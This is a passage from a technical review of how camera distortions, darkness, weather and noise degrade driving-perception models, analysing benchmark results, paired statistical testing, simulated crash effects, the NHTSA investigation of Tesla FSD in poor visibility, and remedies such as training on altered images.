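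Some benchmarks separate night from rain. *CD-FKD* (2026) uses one with clear days, clear nights, rainy dusks, rainy nights and foggy days, and describes rainy nights as the hardest. Comparing its clear and rainy nights is a fair way to measure the effect of rain at night, but the set has no rainy days, so it can't show whether rain reduces performance more at night than by day. ACDC has no rainy nights. *BTSeg* (2023) describes a test set that includes them but has only 225 rain images and 300 night images.

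The labels also contain mistakes. *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) reports that some day images in BDD100K were labelled as night and some night images as day, and that these had to be found by eye. Such errors shrink any measured difference between groups. If 5% of the images in each of two groups belong in the other, the measured gap between their averages is 90% of the true gap.

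BDD100K has little night data for full segmentation. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected its 10,000 segmentation images and found 345 taken at night, 213 in rain and 23 in fog, with unreliable labels. The drivable-area labels are separate, so this problem doesn't affect them.

### Checking road segmentation with lidar

Repeated drives along one route remove many differences between places. Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, drove around the University of Sydney campus every week for six months. Instead of labelling images by hand, they used a lidar, which shadows hardly affect:

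1. Starting from the ground directly ahead of the car, software followed each lidar ring outwards until the angle between neighbouring points became too steep for road.
2. It combined 20 earlier scans and 5 later ones to cover about two thirds of the visible road.
3. It projected these points onto the camera image and calculated the share that the segmentation model had also labelled as road.

On a heavily clouded day, many images scored above 98%. With moderate shadows, scores clustered around 96%. With strong shadows, scores formed two clusters, one above 95% and a smaller one near 84%, because the model failed mainly in particular places, such as under trees.

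Whether Bonnet or ENet performed better also changed from day to day. On Cityscapes, Bonnet's mIoU was 68.4% and ENet's was 66.8%. Their average road scores on campus were as follows.

| Conditions | ENet | Bonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight, strong shadows | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| Good image quality, no shadows | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Poor exposure, strong shadows | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| Poor exposure, strong shadows, a week later | 90.1% | 90.4% |

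Zhou and colleagues conclude that Bonnet is better on bright days with strong shadows, but ENet scored higher on one such day. Three of the four differences between the models are below one point, so the ranking is uncertain. The score also does not penalise areas wrongly labelled as road, so a model that labelled the whole picture as road would get 100%. The method is useful for finding places where a model misses the road, but it needs a second check for pavements and oncoming lanes marked as drivable.

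### Colour strips in eleven driving conditions

Liao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how much an added distortion reduces performance in different conditions. They took 10,000 images from the BDD100K validation set and grouped them by weather, road type and time of day, leaving out small or undefined groups. They randomly divided each group into four equal parts, left one undistorted, and added 1–6, 7–12 or 13–20 simulated colour strips to the others.

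The table gives relative losses in percent, averaged over three networks that detect vehicles and mark the drivable area at the same time: HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP. Detection is measured by mAP50 and drivable area by mIoU.

| Condition | Images | Detection, mild | Detection, moderate | Detection, severe | Drivable area, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,346 | 13.7 | 41.4 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
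| Partly cloudy | 738 | 14.0 | 45.4 | 66.5 | 13.0 |
| Overcast | 1,239 | 10.3 | 40.5 | 64.2 | 12.0 |
| Rain | 738 | 12.3 | 36.9 | 56.3 | 10.9 |
| Snow | 769 | 11.4 | 33.5 | 62.1 | 13.4 |
| City street | 6,112 | 10.3 | 35.8 | 59.3 | 12.5 |
| Residential | 1,253 | 11.8 | 37.8 | 60.9 | 13.0 |
| Highway | 2,499 | 21.7 | 52.6 | 70.9 | 13.7 |
| Daytime | 5,258 | 13.1 | 39.8 | 62.7 | 13.1 |
| Dawn | 778 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 65.1 | 12.1 |
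| Night | 3,929 | 14.7 | 39.1 | 63.7 | 11.8 |

These losses match those calculated from the raw scores. On city streets, severe strips cut A-YOLOM's score from 0.812 to 0.348, a relative loss of (0.812 − 0.348) / 0.812 = 57.1%. HybridNets lost 60.6% and YOLOP 60.1%, so the mean loss is 59.3%. In clear weather, HybridNets fell from 0.755 to 0.250, a relative loss of 66.9%. Liao and colleagues give this loss as 50.5% in one passage, but that figure is the drop in percentage points.

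### Which of the rankings hold up

Liao and colleagues say that strips harm detection least in snow, but their results support this only for strips of moderate strength. Detection performance fell least in overcast images under mild strips and in rainy images under severe ones.

Even the moderate result depends on a single score. HybridNets scored 0.575 on snowy images with moderate strips, 0.058 above A-YOLOM, but scored 0.029 to 0.049 below A-YOLOM in the other ten conditions at that strength. The 0.575 may be a typing error for 0.475, which would fit the pattern, though the published averages use 0.575. Without HybridNets, the order reverses, and the average loss is larger in snow (37.3%) than in rain (36.7%).

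The drivable-area result for rain is more consistent, since rainy images had the smallest relative loss at all three strengths. But they also had the lowest clean scores. HybridNets scored 0.866 on clean images in rain and 0.908 in clear weather, while its scores under severe strips were between 0.785 and 0.796 for all eleven conditions. The model may be predicting the usual shape of a road when the image is badly damaged. If so, the relative loss mostly reflects each condition's clean score.

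Of the three road types, city streets had the smallest drivable-area loss at moderate and severe strength, and residential streets had the smallest at mild strength. The differences are about one point.

The result is clearer for highways, which have the largest detection loss of the three road types at every strength and for every model. Under mild strips, their loss is about twice that of city streets. Highways also lose more in points, so the choice of formula doesn't affect this result.

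Night and day scores, by contrast, drop by similar amounts. Night scores drop slightly more under mild and severe strips and slightly less under moderate ones. Under severe strips, which drop is larger depends on whether it is measured in points or relative to the starting score. Averaged over the models, night scores fell by 48.2 points and day scores by 50.3, but night scores started about 4.5 points lower, so their relative loss was larger.

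All three models detected vehicles better in undistorted rainy images than in clear ones, with HybridNets scoring 0.800 against 0.755. The clear group has a larger share of night images, which explains some of this gap, so comparing the weather labels doesn't isolate the effect of rain. If HybridNets scored 0.740 on every night image and 0.796 on every other one, the mix of night and other images that Becker and colleagues counted in each group would give about 0.762 for clear weather and 0.774 for rain. That difference is about a quarter of the observed gap, though the estimate is rough because AP scores don't average so simply. Differences in roads and traffic may explain the rest.

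### Why highways might lose more

Liao and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that cluttered city streets force the models to focus on finer details, which makes them less sensitive to the strips. Their heat maps, which show the image areas that influence a model, cover two cases of drivable-area errors and don't compare detection on city streets and highways. Each model has the same weights on both kinds of road, so any difference in focus would have to come from how it processes each image.

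A simpler explanation is vehicle size and distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 100 pixels tall at 15 metres and 25 pixels tall at 60 metres. A strip 40 rows high can cover at most 40% of the nearer car but all of the farther one. Highway traffic is probably farther away on average, although a strip at a random height is also less likely to touch a car that appears smaller. The net effect depends on the strips' height, which Liao and colleagues don't state.

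The number of vehicles in a scene also affects precision. If strips make a detector miss half of all vehicles and add two false boxes to every frame, it finds 6 of the 12 vehicles on a city street, and its precision is 6/8 = 0.75. On a highway with 4 vehicles, it finds 2, and its precision is 2/4 = 0.50. Precision falls further on the highway even though the detector misses the same share of vehicles in both places.

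Under severe strips, performance fell 60.9% on residential streets, close to the 59.3% drop on city streets. Many residential streets are less cluttered than city streets but have parked cars close to the camera, so this is weak evidence that distance explains the drop better than clutter does.

To check for a size effect, a tester can calculate recall separately for small and large vehicles. In an invented example, the detector finds 70% of large vehicles and 30% of small ones under strips, on both kinds of road. If 60% of vehicles on city streets are large and 30% on highways, overall recall is 54% on city streets and 42% on highways. Giving each size group the same weight on both roads removes the difference. Any difference that remains after matching for size and number of vehicles would be evidence of another cause, such as clutter.

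### What the design leaves uncertain

Each distortion level uses a different set of images. The 738 rain images are split into four groups of about 185, so the severe group may by chance contain easier or harder scenes than the undistorted one. Dawn, with about 195 images per group, had the smallest loss of the three times of day under mild strips but the largest under moderate and severe strips, a change that small samples could easily cause.

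Becker and colleagues give an idea of the size of this error. They measured how far a person detector's performance curves for random subsets of images lay from the curves for the full set. The median distance was 0.024 with 200 images, 0.015 with 500 and 0.009 with 1,200. If the mAP50 of a rainy group is uncertain by 0.024, the relative loss under severe strips is uncertain by about 3 percentage points. The 9-point gap between rain and clear weather at that strength is then probably real, but the ordering of snow, rain and overcast under mild strips could be chance.

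Agreement among the three networks doesn't remove this error if they all processed the same images. A severe group that happened to contain distant cars would lower all three scores.

The design also limits what the results apply to:

- The detection task has one class, "vehicle", which combines cars, buses, trucks and trains. The results don't show what strips do to the detection of pedestrians or cyclists in any condition.
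- The method for drawing strips doesn't depend on the light, so it can't show whether a camera produces more strips at night.
- Equal numbers of strips don't change day and night images equally. The exchange of colour values turns a bright red car green, but it turns a dark brown (30, 25, 20) only into a grey (25, 25, 25). A night frame may therefore receive a weaker distortion, and testers should report how much the pixel values change.

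*DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving clips with controlled distortions, has a different imbalance in its ten scenarios. All three night scenarios are in the test set, while the freeway and parking-lot scenarios are in the development set. A gap between night and freeway scores could therefore partly reflect other differences between the two sets. Any conclusion about night also depends heavily on just three drives, however many clips and distortions they contain.

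### Pairing frames and resampling drives

Applying every distortion to every frame avoids comparing results from different images. It takes more computing time but no additional labels. In the rain group, each distortion strength would be tested on all 738 images instead of 185.

Scoring clean and distorted versions of the same 738 images gives a more precise comparison than scoring separate sets of 185. If each score from 185 images has a standard error of 0.024, the difference between two scores from separate sets has a standard error of √(0.024² + 0.024²) = 0.034. Using all 738 images for both scores halves each error to 0.012. If the errors in the clean and distorted scores also have a correlation of 0.8, because the same frames are hard in both versions, the standard error of the difference falls to √(2 × 0.012² × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.0076, less than a quarter of 0.034.

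The frames may not be independent, though. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes BDD100K as more than 100,000 clips from more than 50,000 rides, so some clips share a car, a camera and a street. With m frames per drive and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each drive supplied five frames with a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 2.2, and 738 frames would be equivalent to about 335 independent ones. Becker and colleagues group related BDD100K images by the first part of the file name, and their largest group has 48 images.

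A paired test of whether strips cost more at night than by day could run as follows:

1. Fix the conditions, the distortion strength and the score before looking at any results.
2. Make every distorted version of every day and night frame.
3. Calculate the loss by day and the loss at night, and subtract one from the other. This difference is the interaction between distortion and condition.
4. Draw drives at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the frames of a drive together, along with all their distorted versions.
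5. Recalculate every score and the interaction from the drawn drives. AP has to come from the whole set each time, because it is not an average of scores for individual frames.
6. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the interaction.

The tester should calculate the interaction both in points and as a ratio of the shares of the clean score that remain. For severe strips, the averages from Liao and colleagues show a drop of 48.2 points at night and 50.3 by day, an interaction of −2.1 points. Night images kept 36.3% of their clean score and day images 37.3%, a ratio of 0.97. The difference in points suggests a smaller effect at night, while the ratio suggests a slightly larger one. Neither figure has an interval, and the most reasonable reading is that there is no clear difference.

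Pairing clean and distorted frames removes differences in scene content between them, but the day and night frames still show different traffic. The tester can reduce this problem by comparing night and day only within the same road type and weather, and by weighting vehicle sizes equally.

Fixing the comparison in advance matters because a large table always contains a highest and a lowest value. Liao and colleagues report 66 average losses, one for each combination of eleven conditions, three strengths and two tasks. Becker and colleagues made far fewer comparisons, but one of their results still reversed. In one experiment, a method for predicting a detector's behaviour seemed slightly better than its rival, by 0.0012. In a confirmation test with the hypothesis and decision rule fixed beforehand, the rival did better by 0.0008. Both intervals excluded zero. A surprising result for one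 weather condition deserves the same kind of confirmation test, on new frames.

### How much noise the camera adds in the dark

None of the strip results show whether night makes the camera's own output worse. Night does lower the signal-to-noise ratio, because each pixel collects fewer photons. Raw images can show how much this reduces a detector's accuracy.

Pais and colleagues found that their detector returned no boxes around people whose pixels averaged fewer than 3.5 electrons. With a read noise of 2 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio at that level would be about 1.3. The detector may still have produced boxes below its fixed confidence threshold of 0.5. The darkest test images in the dataset were also at about 3.5 electrons, so anything darker was probably unlike the detector's training data.

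These synthetic images were both darker and noisier, so they don't show which change reduced accuracy. Vinaykumar and Kamasani leave the same question open for their low-light images and propose changing the components separately while keeping the average brightness constant. A tester could make four versions of each raw frame: the original, one that is only darker, one with the noise of a dark frame at the original brightness, and one that is both darker and noisier. If most of the accuracy loss occurs in the bright, noisy version, better noise reduction might help. If most of it occurs in the dark version without extra noise, the exposure or tone settings are a more likely cause.

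*RAWild* (2026) compares segmentation models on raw images synthesised from ADE20K. A model given unprocessed raw values had an mIoU of 45.5% in normal light and 36.5% in low light, a relative loss of 20%. The smallest model lost 23%. ADE20K covers everyday scenes, so the figures don't transfer directly to roads.

Real raw images are harder to compare fairly. LOD comes closest to a controlled test because its long and short exposures show the same scenes, but only four of its eight classes are vehicles. The others include bottles, chairs and televisions. *RAWDet-7* (2026) combines about 32,000 day and night images from four raw collections. Two of these are PASCAL RAW, which has only daytime images from a Nikon camera, and NOD, which has only low-light images from a different Nikon and a Sony. A day-night comparison across the whole dataset would therefore partly compare cameras. ROD avoids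 this problem because it uses the same sensor for day and night scenes.

A tester can measure the camera's noise in each condition without any labels. With the car parked, the tester records a motionless part of the scene and subtracts each frame from the next. For each pixel, the standard deviation of these differences divided by √2 is the noise that changes between frames. Repeating this on a lit city street, on an unlit road and in daylight gives realistic noise settings for each. The lights have to be steady, because flicker would count as noise. Fixed-pattern noise cancels in the subtraction and needs a separate measurement with the lens covered.

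Rain and road type affect sensor noise mostly by changing how much light reaches the camera. Heavy cloud reduces the light by day, and an unlit highway is darker than a city street with lamps. The labels "night" and "highway" are therefore imprecise guides to noise, and exposure time and gain are more useful if the camera records them.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Even a short list of conditions and distortions produces many combinations. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a way to list them systematically. It starts from the 30 camera disturbances identified by Li and colleagues and has three stages:

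1. Experts select the disturbances that change pixel values or positions, give each a few states such as "normal", "low" and "high", and record which ones tend to occur together.
2. Within each of five types of disturbance, the tester lists every possible combination of states and removes impossible ones.
3. Each remaining combination becomes part of a safety requirement. In their example, a detector has to identify pedestrians correctly from 50 metres before a crossing under every condition in a defined set.

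The resulting grids have 72 combinations for manufacturing differences, 36 for changes over time, 108 for use, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions between systems. Multiplying the numbers of states in Shahbeigi and colleagues' table gives the same totals for every type except use, so those four grids exclude nothing. The grid for use has 108 of 144 possible combinations. A rule that removes one of the four combinations of a displaced sensor and a vehicle impact could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't state the rule.

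Using separate grids keeps the number of combinations manageable but misses some that matter for camera noise. Low light is in the environment grid and electromagnetic interference is in the grid for interactions between systems, so neither grid includes colour strips at night. Combining all five grids would include this case but produce about 81 million combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work and have not yet tried the method on a model.

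A smaller grid that crosses these types is more practical. Two light levels, dry and wet weather, and city streets and highways make eight driving conditions. Testing each one under five settings (no distortion, night-level noise, row noise, colour strips, and all three distortions together) gives 40 combinations. Software can add the distortions to any frame, so running all 40 takes only computing time.

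BDD100K's validation set has only 286 labelled images of rainy nights, and even fewer for each road type. Before running any model, the tester should count the labelled frames, drives, vehicles and pedestrians in each of the eight conditions. If a condition has too few, the tester can record more data, merge the condition with a similar one, or report it as untested.

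## From lower scores to driving errors

When a detector misses a car in one frame, the miss may not affect how the vehicle drives. The effect depends on how far away the car is, how long the miss lasts, what information the vehicle has from earlier frames and other sensors, and the planner, the software that chooses its path and speed. Neither mAP50 nor mIoU accounts for these factors. Boxes that a vehicle would ignore because they have too little confidence can even raise mAP50, which Liao and colleagues calculated with a confidence threshold of 0.001.

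### When a missed obstacle matters

A vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a camera running at 30 frames per second travels 0.67 metres per frame. If it misses an obstacle for 5 frames, it travels 3.3 metres without reacting, and 20 metres if it misses the obstacle for 30 frames.

Suppose a vehicle with a 30 fps camera is travelling at 20 m/s when a stopped car comes into view 45 metres ahead. The vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react after detecting the car and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 10 + 20² / (2 × 7) = 38.6 metres to stop. If the detector misses the car for the first 5 frames, 41.7 metres remain and the vehicle stops 3 metres short of the car. If the detector misses it for the first 30 frames, only 25 metres remain and the vehicle hits the car at about 14 m/s (50 km/h). If the car had come into view at 100 metres, the vehicle could have stopped in time in both cases.

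Tracking helps with short gaps, because a tracker can keep predicting the position of an object the detector has lost. If a car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just as the detector loses it, a tracker that assumes constant speed is wrong by 8 centimetres after 5 frames and by 3 metres after 30. A tracker also can't predict the position of an object that was never detected, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van during the gap.

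Radar and lidar don't share the camera's noise, so they may still detect the obstacle. However, Possenti and colleagues point out that systems that combine sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The vehicle may then keep driving with less backup than its engineers assumed.

The same missed detection can be harmless or dangerous depending on the manoeuvre the planner chooses. Missing a car in the next lane has no effect while the vehicle stays in its own lane, but could cause a crash if the vehicle changes lanes. A false detection can also be dangerous if it makes the vehicle brake hard in traffic.

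### Injecting perception errors directly

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) left out the camera images and changed the list of objects that a simulated vehicle received. The vehicle had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, where five cars had right of way. Of the 18,356 simulations, 8,695 had no injected errors and served as the baseline, though they still included some sensor error.

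The table compares the odds of a collision with the baseline odds. Odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision.

| Injected error | Collision odds, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 |
| Invented vehicle | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

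The baseline odds of a collision were about 0.01, so even the highest ratio corresponds to a collision in about one run in 15 to 20.

The effect depended strongly on which car the error involved. When the vehicle missed or falsely detected the first car in the row, the collision odds were 6.1 times the baseline. For the third car, they were 0.24 times the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference to the speeds and positions in this scenario. AP does not account for which car an error involves.

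Duration also affected the odds of a collision. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. At the crossing cars' top speed of 15 m/s, the longer delay puts each car 8.7 metres from its perceived position. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds by 2.3, and permanent errors multiplied them by 3.9.

These ratios probably understate the effect of an error when it occurs. The software activated each permanent error with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% per run, so on average only about 18% of those runs contained an active error.

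The same arithmetic casts doubt on Nascimento and colleagues' finding that permanent errors reduced the average minimum distance to other cars by 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would have to fall by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the original distance. Something else must have differed between the baseline and the other runs, perhaps the timing of the control software. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision stayed near the baseline at error probabilities of 1% and 5% and rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

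The study has no image-level scores, so it can't convert a fall in mAP50 into a number of collisions. A tester could make that connection by running a detector on distorted video, recording when it loses each object, and removing the same objects from the simulation for the same length of time.

### Driving on distorted frames

Ceccarelli and Secci tested a complete driving system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system used only a front camera and a speed sensor. It predicted five points along the road ahead, and a simple controller steered towards them. The researchers ran the system 150 times on clean images and 150 times with each of 17 camera failures, for 2,700 runs and about 80 simulated hours. A run failed if the car hit something or took too long.

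The car had 4 collisions on clean images, 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with faint dark stripes. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Noise was among the five worst failures, even though the system's training had included Gaussian noise. As in the KITTI test, it is unclear how strong the noise was in grey levels.

The researchers also tested the same types of failure on object detectors, so their results give a rough check on whether detection scores predict driving performance. The table shows the AP of the four single-camera detectors.

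| Failure | Car detection, AP | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89 | 4 collisions |
| Faint dark stripes | At most about 4 points lower | 6 collisions |
| Strong blur | Below 60 | Among the five worst |
| Broken lens | 82–87 on average | Among the five worst |
| Strong colour fringes | 7–34 | Not among the five worst |

The stripes and blur fit the prediction, but the broken lens and the colour fringes don't. Part of the mismatch may arise because the detection test averaged over 16 pictures of broken lenses, while the driving test used only one, which may have been unusually bad. The simulated frames were also much smaller than KITTI's, so the same blur setting affected a larger share of the picture.

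Some runs on straight roads succeeded with a black image because the car drove straight ahead and met nothing. Black images are therefore a useful control, because a route that a car can complete without seeing reveals little about perception. Most collisions happened in turns. In a few other runs, the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never started again, which counted as a failure but not a collision.

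*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) compared more kinds of distortion. It tested the segmentation model SegFormer on computer-generated street scenes. It also tested DAVE-2, a separate network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five strengths of each distortion in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, so each success rate below comes from 50 runs. Jitter is how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, and the jitter figures cover only the successful runs in Udacity.

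| Distortion | Segmentation IoU | Success, Udacity | Success, Donkey Car | Jitter, Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% | 44.8% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% | 9.4% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% | 11.0% |
| Speckle noise | 0.58 | 88% | 100% | 20.0% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% | 14.4% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% | 13.8% |

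Impulse noise cut IoU by 38% but hardly affected the success rate, while snow barely changed IoU but caused 70% of Udacity runs to fail. Across the 31 distortions with both scores, the correlation between IoU and success, calculated from the published averages, is only 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. Results from the two simulators are also only weakly correlated (0.30).

Segmentation scores therefore did not predict driving success in this benchmark. But SegFormer didn't control the car, and its test used different images. DAVE-2 may also rely on different features than SegFormer does. A fairer test would use a driving system that contains the segmentation model and score both the model and the driving on the same frames.

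A car can also drive poorly in a run that counts as a success. Under Gaussian noise, most Udacity runs succeeded, but jitter was about 16 times as high as on clean images. A run counted as a failure only if the car left its lane or ran out of time, so these results don't measure how noise affects the car's response to a pedestrian.

In this benchmark, false colours are the closest match to colour strips because they swap, invert or average colour channels. However, they affect the whole frame, while strips affect only part of it. The large difference between simulators makes it hard to predict how strips would affect a real car.

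### Two errors in the drivable area

Liao and colleagues looked for drivable-area errors that could plausibly lead to a crash and described two, but they did not simulate driving. In one, the model marked an oncoming lane as drivable after they added colour strips. In the other, the area the model marked as drivable shrank sharply.

A falsely added lane is dangerous if the planner uses it, for example to pass a parked truck. A vehicle with a reliable map or lane detector might reject that path. A shrunken drivable area could make the vehicle brake or stop for no reason, which is safer on an empty street than on a highway.

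Liao and colleagues illustrate both errors with selected pictures and don't report how often either occurs. The pictures show that the errors are possible, but they can't support an estimate of risk. The average mIoU can't either, because it doesn't distinguish an added lane from scattered errors at the road's edge.

In the example of the shrunken area, a heat map showed less attention on the correct regions even under mild strips. Under stronger strips, the attention moved back towards its original pattern. If the error also appears under mild strips and fades under stronger ones, a tester who checks only the strongest distortion could miss it. A tester could measure how often the model wrongly marks the oncoming lane as drivable by counting the video clips in which it marks more than a set share of that lane for several frames in a row.

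### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Field investigations can reveal whether a vehicle detects that its camera images have become unreliable. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead, according to an NHTSA description in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. It is also meant to warn the driver when visibility is poor.

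NHTSA later upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the agency has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant, but it is not a final finding. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

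Jalopnik quotes the NHTSA report as stating that in the crashes reviewed, the system didn't detect the poor visibility or warn the driver "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the warning function after the pedestrian's death, but a later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

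NHTSA is also investigating the design of the warning. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek, describes 24 information requests that NHTSA sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026. The requests cover, among other subjects, a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

Glare, fog and dust change the light before it reaches the sensor, so these crashes are not evidence about sensor noise or banding. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the investigation started from crashes and not from all drives in poor visibility. NHTSA said Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of limits in its data. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page were fully redacted or contained redaction requests.

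The investigation is still relevant to camera testing, because a vehicle needs to detect unreliable images whatever the cause. At 20 m/s, a driver warned one second before impact has only 20 metres left. A test should therefore record how quickly the vehicle flags a distorted image, how often it flags clean images by mistake, and how many objects the detector misses in frames that the vehicle does not flag.

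### Using the results in a safety argument

A safety argument is a set of claims, each backed by evidence, for why a vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable. The cause of the noise, rather than its appearance in the image, determines whether a noise test belongs under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448.

ISO 26262 distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure, as Possenti and colleagues explain. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a loose connector. It can cause an error, which is a wrong value, such as rows with false colours. The error can lead to a failure, in which the camera stops working as intended. The safety argument has to cover how often the fault occurs, whether the vehicle detects it, and whether the vehicle responds before anyone is in danger. A distortion test mainly provides evidence about the consequences. It can't measure how often the fault occurs, and testers still lack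 published figures for this.

Photon noise on an unlit road falls under ISO 21448, because no part of the camera is faulty. The noise is a performance limit, and the darkness is its triggering condition. The safety argument has to cover how often vehicles meet that condition and how well they handle it. Deliberate interference is a cybersecurity problem and falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

Under either standard, a requirement such as "mAP50 must stay above 0.6" is hard to justify, because it has no clear link to a crash. A limit on how long the vehicle may miss an obstacle is easier to defend. For a stationary obstacle that comes into view at distance d, the longest tolerable gap is:

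t = (d − v × t_r − v² / 2a) / v

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t_r its reaction time and a its braking deceleration. The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, braking at 7 m/s² on dry roads and 4 m/s² on wet ones, and 30 frames per second. The distances are illustrative.

| Scenario | Speed | Obstacle visible from | Longest tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street, dry | 10 m/s | 20 m | 0.79 s (23 frames) |
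| City street, wet | 10 m/s | 20 m | 0.25 s (7 frames) |
| Main road, dry | 20 m/s | 45 m | 0.32 s (9 frames) |
| Main road, wet | 20 m/s | 45 m | None |
| Highway, dry | 30 m/s | 120 m | 1.36 s (40 frames) |

The same detector could therefore pass on a dry city street and fail on a wet one, even if it misses the obstacle in the same frames. A real limit would also need to include a safety margin and account for moving obstacles.

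The safety team also has to decide, before testing, how often a longer gap is acceptable in each scenario. Stricter limits require more testing. If a detector completes 300 independent approaches to an obstacle with no overlong gaps, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 approaches without a failure.

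On the wet main road, the vehicle can't stop in time even with a perfect detector. If it slowed from 20 to 15 m/s, it could still stop in time after a detection gap of up to 0.62 seconds, or 18 frames.

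## Testing whether a remedy works

A slower car can tolerate a longer gap in detection, but engineers can also try to prevent the gap. They can train the model on altered images, restore each frame before it reaches the model, design the camera and the model together, or detect faulty frames and stop relying on them. Researchers have published results for all four remedies, but most tests leave out something a buyer would need to know, such as how much the remedy reduces accuracy on clean frames.

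### What a fair test needs

A remedy usually involves extra training, data or computing, any of which can raise a score by itself. A fair test separates these effects:

1. Train two models from the same starting weights, on the same clean images and for the same number of steps, and apply the remedy to only one.
2. Keep separate distortions for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. Michaelis and colleagues set aside four, including speckle noise, for choosing settings, apart from the 15 in their final test. A model trained on lost rows could face rainbow bands in its final test.
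3. Report the clean score beside the score for each distortion.
4. Give results for each scenario, because a remedy that helps by day may do nothing at night.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, since two runs of the same recipe can differ.
6. Measure the added delay on the vehicle's own hardware.

The clean score matters because most frames are undistorted. If a remedy lowers the score by c points on clean frames and raises it by g points on distorted ones, the average improves only when the share of distorted frames exceeds c / (c + g). With a loss of 2 points and a gain of 10, that threshold is 17%. Below it, a safety team might still accept the loss if the faults are dangerous enough, or keep both models and switch to the robust one when the camera reports a fault.

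### Training on altered images

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues repainted training images with the textures of randomly chosen paintings. This preserves the outlines of cars and people but replaces their surface texture, so the network has to rely more on shape. Since noise mainly damages texture, relying on shape should also help with noisy frames. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN trained on ordinary images, with and without the repainted images added.

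| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clean | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 distortions | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, dense simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The gains are large on simulated distortions but small in real conditions. The "rainy" images are a weak test of performance in rain, because many show only wet roads.

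The combined training set also has twice as many images as the ordinary set. If the detector trained for the same number of epochs on each, it took twice as many training steps on the combined set, which may explain part of the gain. Training on only the repainted images, which are equal in number to the ordinary ones, raised the score on distorted Cityscapes images to 14.7 but lowered the score on clean images to 28.5.

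The drop in clean score from combined training varies between datasets. On Cityscapes, combined training raises the average score once more than 2% of frames are distorted. On COCO, it lowered the score by 1.7 points on clean images and raised it by 2.2 on distorted ones, so more than 44% of images must be distorted for the average to rise. The later training method by Lee and colleagues did not lower the clean score on Cityscapes.

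Training on the expected fault is more direct. Zhang and colleagues added simulated colour strips to 1,000 COCO images, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. They also fine-tuned each detector on the clean versions of the 700 training images, a control that many studies lack. The scores are mean average precision over the ten IoU thresholds.

| Detector | Clean images, original model | Strips, original model | Strips, after extra clean training | Strips, after training on strips |
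|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

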